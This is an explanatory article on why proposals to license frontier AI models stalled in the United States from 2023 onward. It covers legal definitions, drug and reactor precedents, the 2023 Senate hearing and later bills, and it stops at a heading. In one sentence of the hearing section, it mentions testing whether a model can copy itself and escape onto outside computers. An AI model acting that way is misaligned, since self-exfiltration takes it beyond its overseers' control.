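# Why frontier AI licensing proposals stalled in the United States after 2023

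## What a license for frontier AI would be, and how one could become law

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini today. A license for frontier AI would require a developer to get permission from a public authority before training, releasing or operating such a model. The United States has no such license, but in 2023 some industry leaders and senators supported the idea. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to issue licenses. The law firm Pillsbury, which followed the hearing, reported open support from senators of both parties. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon made a similar proposal. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation that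 included licensing.

By October 2026 Congress had not enacted a licensing law for frontier AI. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that explicitly rejected the idea. Its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. "Stalled" describes the record up to October 2026 and is not a prediction, since members of Congress have recently introduced bills that would grant stronger powers than most of the earlier bills that failed.

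### The default rule

People in this debate have used the word "licensing" loosely, and the legal definition is also broad. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, counts permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships and any "other form of permission" as licenses. In each case, acting without the permission is unlawful. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, similarly called a license an act of exclusion in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He traced licensing back to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a license to transfer crown lands, and cited as a later example a 1552 English law that required licenses for alehouses.

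In the United States, by contrast, companies can develop frontier AI without a license. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI licensing, noted that any firm could train a model of any size, at any level of risk, without asking permission. No federal law has changed that since.

Suppose a developer has finished training a model called Heron and plans to start selling it on June 1. If Heron needs a license, the developer must first apply for one and supply evidence that the model meets the agency's standard. If the agency has not answered by June 1, the developer cannot start selling Heron that day.

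Under a registration rule, the developer also has to act first, but it only sends the agency a notice with details such as its name, the model's name and the amount of computation used in training. Filing the notice fulfills the developer's duty, so Heron goes on sale on June 1 as planned even if nobody at the agency reads it. If the agency could reject the filing, or make Heron's sale illegal by removing it from the register, the registration would in effect be a license, which is presumably why the statutory definition includes registrations.

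Beyond giving notice, a transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they can release a model without anyone's approval. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, is an example. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that it covers reporting and grants no authority over deployment. Such laws also tend to let the company decide what its safety plan contains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found few substantive standards in existing rules, which generally require a developer to have some safety and security policy but, depending on the jurisdiction, may not require a detailed one. Heron could therefore be sold lawfully with a rather thin safety plan. Whether publication improves safety in practice is an open question; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged the new requirements too recent for a detailed assessment.

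Under voluntary review, neither the developer nor the government has to act. The June 2026 order sets up such a scheme. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order would not stop Heron's developer from declining, or from taking part and then selling Heron despite an alarming test result. A company may still have commercial or political reasons to cooperate, such as hoping for government contracts or fearing a harsher law. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had publicly compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market by withholding its approval, but the order gives no agency that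 power over Heron.

A blocking power is the authority to stop or suspend a model that would otherwise be lawful to release. It is the hardest of these instruments to tell from a license, because both can keep a model off the market. Under a blocking power, however, Heron goes on sale unless the government learns that it exists, collects evidence about it and issues an order.

Much of the practical difference between a license and a blocking power appears when the agency is slow or short of staff. A backlog of license applications holds up every developer, including those whose models are harmless, while a backlog under a blocking power lets every model through, including any that are dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper that set out many of the options, contrasts licensing, which is anticipatory, with enforcement that punishes non-compliance after the fact. But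 it would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to their risks.

Wheeler objects to licensing for a different reason. His old agency oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum, and in his experience they came to protect their holders. Broadcasters persuaded the government to weaken or drop the public duties attached to their licenses. This is regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or regulator to serve the firms it should restrain. Instead of licenses, he wanted a new agency to enforce binding standards for everyone who offers AI. The spectrum comparison is imperfect because radio frequencies are scarce, so a license for one firm shuts out another, whereas an AI agency could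 license every developer that met its standard. His objection still applies to the cost of compliance, which a large company bears more easily than a small one. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes this too, and suggests subsidies for smaller developers.

### What the license could attach to

So far, the developer has needed permission to release Heron. A law could instead license the developer as an organization, as banking law licenses banks, and leave it freer to decide on particular models. It could also license the training run, before Heron exists, or the data center. Licensing the data center would put the duty on whoever operates the computers, often a different company from the developer. An article in The Conversation proposed licensing the auditors who examine AI systems, arguing that an agency that licensed AI companies themselves might fall under those companies' influence.

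The case for licensing the development of a model, as well as its release, is that some risks arise before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that thieves can steal a finished model, that employees can leak it, and that developers often use models internally or test them with outside workers long before a public launch. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Similar requirements exist in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, submit to inspections and follow handling rules.

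Any such law also has to specify which models it covers. The usual method is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. The alternative is to test what a model can do. Testing measures danger more directly, but full results are available only once the model exists, which is too late to decide whether to license its training.

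*Certified Safe* joins several of these stages into one process. Before starting a training run above the threshold, a developer would need a training authorization. It would apply with the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's capabilities will progress, and proof of security measures. During training, which would be monitored, the regulator and the developer would draw up requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training. If the regulator were satisfied with the results, it would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful deployment and the duties that continue afterward. The scheme borrows most from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

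### Drugs and reactors as working models

Advocates of licensing cite drug approval more often than any other precedent. The *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. To apply, the manufacturer files full reports of its studies, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labeling. Within 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, the FDA must either approve the application or offer a hearing. The manufacturer has to prove safety, since the agency must refuse approval if the tests show the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. A company that loses can appeal to a federal court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The government can later withdraw an approval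 on new evidence, and can suspend it immediately if it finds an imminent hazard to public health.

In drug law, the FDA's silence has sometimes counted as permission. FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* explains that under the original 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Congress did not require an affirmative decision until 1962. The current statute still lets clinical trials begin 30 days after the sponsor submits its information, though the FDA can halt a trial at any time. The drafter of an AI law would also have to choose between automatic permission and an affirmative decision. A "license" for Heron that took effect automatically after 60 days would work much more like a blocking power with a waiting period than like modern drug approval.

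Nuclear law applies its default earlier in a product's life. The U.S. Code prohibits manufacturing, possessing or using a reactor without a license from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The *Requirement for license* section of a newer set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations repeats the prohibition. In the traditional process, a company first needs a construction permit, which according to the NRC allows it to build the plant but not run it, and then an operating license.

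The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the steps in between. The applicant submits a safety analysis covering the design, the site and hypothetical accidents. NRC staff review it, an independent advisory committee reviews it again, and a three-member board holds a public hearing before the NRC can issue a construction permit. To get an operating license, the company files a final analysis of the plant, and members of the public whose interests are at stake may request another hearing. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation and sets in advance the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The Commission must verify the results before the plant may run.

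The parallel with AI is fairly natural, since training corresponds to construction and release to operation. But drug and reactor regulators have had decades to work out what an applicant must demonstrate and how. *Frontier AI Regulation* found in 2023 that no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed, and *Certified Safe* lists writing specific requirements and designing reliable experiments to check them among the main obstacles to its own plan. Congress could therefore require a license for Heron without settling what an applicant must prove to get one.

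### Two routes to a federal license

The straightforward route is a statute. Congress would prohibit the activity without a license, specify which models are covered, and name the authority that grants licenses. It would also set a standard for decisions, a deadline, a right of appeal and penalties. The authority could be a new agency, as Altman suggested, or an existing department with new powers. The authority would then need money, which Congress appropriates separately, and would have to write detailed regulations before the first application arrived.

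The other route is an executive order. A president can direct federal agencies without Congress, but an order that binds private companies generally has to rest on a power granted by an existing statute. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense. Orders are quick to issue, but a later president can revoke them just as quickly. States can also legislate, though a federal statute may preempt, or override, their laws.

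### The path through Congress

Suppose a senator introduces a bill to license models like Heron. The Senate refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Because AI touches commerce, the courts, homeland security and defense, a committee that holds well-attended hearings on AI may not be the one that receives the bill. Most bills never get a markup, the meeting at which committee members debate amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. The committee's chair decides whether to schedule one.

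The fastest way to pass a bill on the Senate floor is unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote as long as no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader must find floor time, and opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of 100 members, vote to end it. Passage takes only a simple majority, but in practice 41 senators can prevent the vote. A budget procedure called reconciliation avoids the 60-vote threshold and needs only a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a licensing requirement would probably count as one. Sponsors can also try to attach their text to a bill that Congress regards as essential, such as the annual defense authorization, if the leaders managing that bill let them.

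The House of Representatives has its own committees and passes bills by simple majority. Both chambers must pass identical text within the same two-year Congress, because unfinished bills lapse when it ends. The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat is filled and everyone votes.

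A veto or a failed vote leaves a public record of who was responsible, but a chair's decision not to schedule a markup usually leaves none. Researchers therefore often have to infer why a bill failed from who supported it, who lobbied against it and what passed in its place. The questions for each attempt since 2023 are whether the proposal really required prior permission, who backed and opposed it, what stopped or narrowed it, and what the government adopted instead.

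## The 2023 proposals from OpenAI, Microsoft, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley

Altman proposed licensing on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier and GPT-4, then its most capable model, two months earlier. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows a warm reception for Altman but considerable doubt about licensing.

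### Altman's request

In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" combining licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above a capability threshold. In his written testimony, he asked for licensing or registration, which would allow a much weaker rule.

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, got a more definite answer when he asked whether AI tools should require a license, as building a nuclear power plant does. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to take the license away. Graham thought the risk of losing their business would give companies a reason to behave.

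John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day." Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

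Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models such a law would cover. Altman said it would be easiest to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate or influence a person's beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents.

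Altman's first example, a model that can influence someone's beliefs, fits badly with another of his answers. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, told the witnesses that she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he wanted licensing as models approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and not for what models could do at the time. He said this might take a long time. Yet earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. If influencing beliefs is enough to require a license, OpenAI probably needed one already, whereas a rule limited to systems close to AGI might not have applied to anyone for years.

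### Disagreement among the witnesses and senators

Marcus wanted the government to review an AI product before a company released it to 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would check it. He was willing to let companies try a system on a million or even ten million users first. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. His rule would not cover a very capable model that its developer used only internally, whereas Altman's license would cover development too.

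Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself. IBM's "precision regulation" would set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. For example, a bank that used a model to decide on loans might have to test it for bias, while a company that used the same model to write jokes would face few requirements. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so." She allowed that some tools might need a license. She later softened, telling Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could "absolutely" envision a specialized agency alongside the existing regulators.

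Her main argument was that existing regulators could act on present harms immediately, and she did not want creating a new agency to delay them. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono raised a different problem with rules based on use. The same tool can write a joke or produce election fraud, so a regulator may have no single use to classify.

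The senators were divided as well. Pillsbury named Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. None of the four belonged to the subcommittee, though Durbin chaired the full Judiciary Committee and Graham was its senior Republican. Supporting an agency was also a weaker position than supporting a license. Of the thirteen senators who spoke in the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, only Graham and Welch clearly said that developers should need a license. Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency" without saying what it should do, and Booker talked about monitoring and safety rules.

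Several others had reservations. Kennedy called Marcus's proposal for a review like the FDA's "a good one" but was not sure he agreed with it. Blumenthal, drawing on his twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. He preferred that Congress create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by generative AI could sue the company. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from his office, put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

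Support for licensing at the hearing was bipartisan only because Graham, a Republican, backed it. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) that day found no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules.

### Microsoft's blueprint and the July paper

Nine days later, Brad Smith presented Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) at an event in Washington. The paper divided the industry into applications, the models behind them, and the data centers and cloud services that run the models. For applications, Microsoft mostly wanted courts and agencies to apply existing law. For "highly capable" models, it wanted new regulations and licensing, preferably under a new agency. Companies that operate the infrastructure would have separate duties.

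Microsoft also proposed licensing data centers. The government would designate AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water supply or city traffic. Operators would have to build "safety brakes" into those systems, test the brakes regularly, and run the systems only in licensed data centers, which would provide a second brake if the one inside the system failed.

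Microsoft also borrowed from banking rules, which require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. It wanted developers of powerful models to "know the cloud" on which they build and run them, and companies that sell access for sensitive uses to know their customers. Such checks could also help a licensing agency find out who was training large models and catch anyone doing so without a license.

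Later in 2023, Microsoft published an Indian edition of the blueprint. According to The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, the company wanted licenses there to depend on security protections and compliance with export controls. Microsoft also offered its expertise to help the government decide which models should need a license, so the threshold had not yet been decided.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper published in July, would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. Its first author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford, and his many co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that regulation needed a process for setting safety standards, a system of registration and reporting to show the government what companies were building, and a way to make companies comply,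 which could be licensing. The standards it suggested were risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, release decisions that take the assessment into account, and monitoring after deployment. Altman had put the licensing agency first on his list, but the paper put standards first because an agency without them has no principled way to refuse an applicant.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

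On September 8, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a legislative framework that outlined the provisions a bill should contain but included no statutory text. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections, the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported.

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and supply information about their models. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators also wanted Congress to consider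 letting state attorneys general enforce the rules.

These conditions concern how a company runs itself. The licensing paragraph requires a testing program but does not set a result that a model must achieve. It also leaves unclear whether a licensed company needs permission again for each new model it builds. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a plan to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licenses, which suggests a license for the organization. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the provision, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that companies would have to apply for and receive a license when developing such models. That could mean a separate license for each model, in which case the oversight body, rather than the developer, would decide whether a model like Heron could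 go on sale.

Licensing was one of five parts of the framework. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, listed the others as legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The accountability part included the right to sue AI companies, which Hawley had asked for in May. It would cover privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, according to *Oversight of AI* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework would also make clear that Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

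Hawley had therefore endorsed the kind of agency he distrusted in May, as part of a package that would also have allowed lawsuits. He may have changed his mind about agencies, or he may have accepted one in exchange for the right to sue. His endorsement was evidence that he supported the package as a whole, but not that he or like-minded Republicans would vote for licensing alone.

### How far the industry would go

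Not all large AI companies agreed with OpenAI and Microsoft. In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" approach over a single department of AI. The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. NIST would advise the agencies that already oversee banking, health care and other fields, and those agencies would regulate AI in their own areas. Google's position was much closer to IBM's than to OpenAI's.

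On July 21, the White House announced less demanding, voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They did not promise to wait for anyone's approval before releasing a model. The testing commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, so they required no new testing of existing products. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect.

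Some observers believed the reasons OpenAI and Microsoft gave for requesting a license. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter Altman, sat next to him and said for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Blumenthal telling reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs." These impressions do not prove much. Neither does Altman's testimony that he owned no equity in OpenAI, since the company's investors, including Microsoft, certainly hoped to profit.

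Altman's proposals are better evidence of his motives. He accepted that an agency could take away OpenAI's right to operate, and he repeatedly asked Congress to spare startups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use. He warned Welch against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He would be unlikely to have volunteered that argument if he wanted to use regulation against small competitors.

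The proposals can be read as an attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to keep out rivals. The exemption for small developers is consistent with this reading, because it lasts only until a developer becomes a serious competitor. A startup whose next model approached OpenAI's best would cross the threshold and have to pay for lawyers, auditors and testing before it had much revenue. Altman also told Booker that having few companies at the leading edge had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer to watch. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so a rule that sent some customers to licensed data centers could bring it business if small cloud companies found the license harder to get. Critics also worried that developers of open-source models might never qualify for a license, because they cannot recall a model once it is public.

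Google's lack of support for licensing is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the proposals were mainly a way to protect incumbents. Google was larger than OpenAI and could have afforded any license, so it should have wanted licensing too if that suspicion were right. Google may have judged that it would save more under weaker rules from familiar agencies than it would earn from a barrier against rivals, but that would mean licensing did not clearly benefit every big company.

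TIME reported in June 2023, based on documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the draft of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that brings duties on testing, transparency and human oversight. At the May hearing, Blumenthal had described industries that tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules," though he thought the witnesses before him were different. The lobbying in Europe suggests that OpenAI was more like those industries than he thought.

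Altman wanted a license for systems more powerful than GPT-4 and resisted heavy duties on less powerful ones. A person can sincerely hold both views, but the combination also put little immediate burden on OpenAI, because the rule it opposed would have bound it sooner than the rule it supported. Separating sincere concern from self-interest would require seeing how OpenAI responded to a detailed American bill that covered its current products at real expense, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework was too vague to provide that test. When Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from what he had said in 2023, which shows at least that his support for licensing was not firm.

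### The missing specifications

The supporters of licensing did not agree on which models to license. Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer should need a license, so OpenAI would have needed one immediately if Congress had adopted their proposal. Altman had told Senator Hirono that the scheme was not meant for current systems, and the voluntary commitments did not cover models already released. Neither Altman nor the senators specified a computing threshold for licensing, and Altman said he was just opining when he listed capabilities. CSET observed that the government would have to define the key elements of the framework before it could license anyone.

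The three licensing schemes also differed in what an applicant must prove, so an unsafe model would have a very different chance of reaching the market under each. Suppose Heron is very useful to medical researchers but also gives some help to a person trying to make a dangerous virus. If Altman's agency used a pass-or-fail test for biological risks, Heron could fail whatever its benefits. Under Marcus's safety case, the reviewers would weigh the virus risk against the medical benefits and might approve Heron. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley conditions, the developer could perhaps get its license by showing that it had a proper testing program and had recorded the problem.

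It was just as unclear who the regulator would be. Altman and Microsoft wanted a new agency, and Marcus thought it should have Cabinet rank. The senators called only for an "independent oversight body" and did not say whether Congress would create a new agency or place the body inside an existing department. They also did not say how many experts it would employ or who would pay them, although Blumenthal himself had expected new agencies to fail on those points.

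Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. A year after the senators announced the framework, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, still listed it as proposed but not enacted. It was 2025 before the two senators introduced a bill that would let the government keep an advanced model off the market.

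## Why Congress created no agency to issue licenses, 2023–2024

Besides Blumenthal and Hawley, other senators were preparing AI legislation in 2023. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had formed a working group with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group had no formal power to write laws, but Schumer largely decided which bills reached the Senate floor. If the four had asked for a licensing agency, the committees would have had good reason to draft a bill for one.

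### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

After three briefings for senators that summer, the group held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn. It kept the press and public out and had senators moderate, hoping that people who rarely met would argue candidly. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). The roadmap lists 31 people for the first forum, on September 13. Fifteen worked for technology companies, including Altman, Brad Smith, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The others included three union leaders and several civil rights advocates. In October the group heard both Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most AI regulation, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

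Altman and Smith, who both took part, had asked Congress for licensing a few months earlier. Without a public transcript, it is hard to tell how many of the other participants agreed with them.

By January 2024, Young was saying the Senate would pursue a series of limited AI bills instead of a comprehensive package. The Washington Times (2024) reported in April that work on AI laws in Congress had become very slow. Altman had just visited Young's office and still had no clear idea when a bill might advance.

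The group published its roadmap on May 15. Its most specific request was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, a figure it took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body. The group also wanted funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST that tests AI models.

The senators were vaguer about safety. They encouraged companies to test their systems and withhold any that fell short of industry standards. They asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, but did not say who would judge the results or whether anyone could block the release of a model that failed. None of their recommendations called for a license or a new agency to regulate AI.

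One recommendation on national security could have led to stricter controls than a license. The group asked the committees to consider when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and suggested the Department of Energy's rules for nuclear secrets as a model. If the government classified Heron, the developer presumably could not sell it to the public.

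The group presented its recommendations as areas of consensus, so a proposal that divided senators would have been hard to include. The omission of licensing suggests that the four members could not agree on it, or that they expected too few of their colleagues to support it. They did not rule it out, but left the committees to choose a "risk regime" and asked only that it focus on what AI systems can do, protect companies' proprietary information, and leave room for innovation.

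### The Graham–Warren bill

Lindsey Graham had compared AI licenses to nuclear ones at the May 2023 hearing. On July 27, he and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, a 158-page bill to regulate large technology companies. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, called it the first outline of the kind of agency that Altman and Marcus had discussed.

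The Warren-Graham bill would create a commission with its own Office of Licensing. The commission would share enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). Only "dominant platforms," which the bill defines by monthly users and annual sales, would need a license. A summary from Senator Lindsey Graham's office names Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. The definition of a platform also covers services that answer user queries from a large volume of information, and Lenhart thought this would probably include generative AI tools.

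A company would need the license once it met the definition. Every year its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have to certify that it was following the act's rules on matters such as competition, privacy and content moderation. The office could revoke the license for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that had harmed people, if the company had done nothing to address it.

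Whether a company needed a license would therefore depend on its size, not on what its models could do. A startup with few users could release Heron without a license, however dangerous the model, though the startup would still have a duty not to design a service likely to injure people. A company that already held a license could apparently release Heron without submitting it for a safety test. Lenhart was uneasy that the bill did not classify products by risk. But she noted that licensing by risk can keep new firms out of a market, whereas this bill would require licenses only for very large companies.

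The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no sponsors besides Graham and Warren and no later action. The bill's failure is weak evidence about AI licensing, because large companies had other reasons to oppose it. Lenhart thought, for instance, that it might force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses.

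### Romney's license and the bill that dropped it

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the effort that came closest to a license for frontier models. He worked with Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. In April 2024 they sent Schumer's working group a short proposal, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), and AGORA keeps a copy.

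The proposal covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they are general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report the largest purchases. A developer would have to notify the government before starting a training run, protect the model from theft, and get a license before releasing it. The regulator would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

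The license would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. Heron's developer, for example, might be allowed to sell it to hospitals and university laboratories but not to the general public. The tiers also addressed critics' fear that open-source developers could never qualify for a license.

The four senators left open whether the licenses would be issued by the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body that would coordinate several agencies, like the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the proposal as one of the first in Congress to deal directly with extreme risks. The senators wanted comments by May 17 (Office of Senator Jack Reed,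 *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The working group published its roadmap, which proposed no license, two days earlier.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Romney introduced on December 19, dropped the license and added Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a sponsor. It would set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if it found that the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison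 for up to ten years, and the office could fine violators up to $1 million a day.

The office could review a model but did not have to, so the bill created a power to block models rather than a licensing requirement. The bill did not clearly require a developer to wait during a review, though it let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation, which might have closed that gap.

Advocates of stricter rules still liked the bill, and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. But that Congress had about two weeks left, and Romney was retiring. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after the bill's introduction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025)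 noted in February 2025 that nobody had scheduled it for reintroduction. The sponsors had replaced a license with a weaker power too late to find out whether that would win more votes.

### The bill that left committee

Meanwhile, the Commerce Committee had been working on a bill with much milder rules. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* that November. By the end of 2024 it had eight sponsors, four from each party.

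The bill regulates uses of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "critical-impact" systems, which influence decisions about biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice in ways that put safety or constitutional rights at significant risk. The Commerce Department would write testing standards for these systems. The organizations that deploy them would then certify their own compliance (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). Heron would fall outside these rules until someone used it for a purpose such as controlling a power grid.

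An organization would also have to assess the risks of a critical-impact system at least 30 days before launch. It would then have 90 days to send the government a report, which could arrive two months after the system went into use. Under the version the committee approved, the Secretary of Commerce "may not prohibit" an organization from making a system public based on a review of that report.

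Although the bill did not include a license, the Future of Life Institute described it as the most comprehensive framework for regulating high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress. But the institute wanted fines that grew with a company's revenue.

The committee voted for the self-certification bill on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan. Its chair, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, formally reported the bill to the Senate on December 18, the day before Romney introduced his. The bill went onto the Senate calendar and lapsed in January 2025, but it got further than the license Graham and Warren proposed or the blocking power Romney proposed.

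### The arguments against an agency

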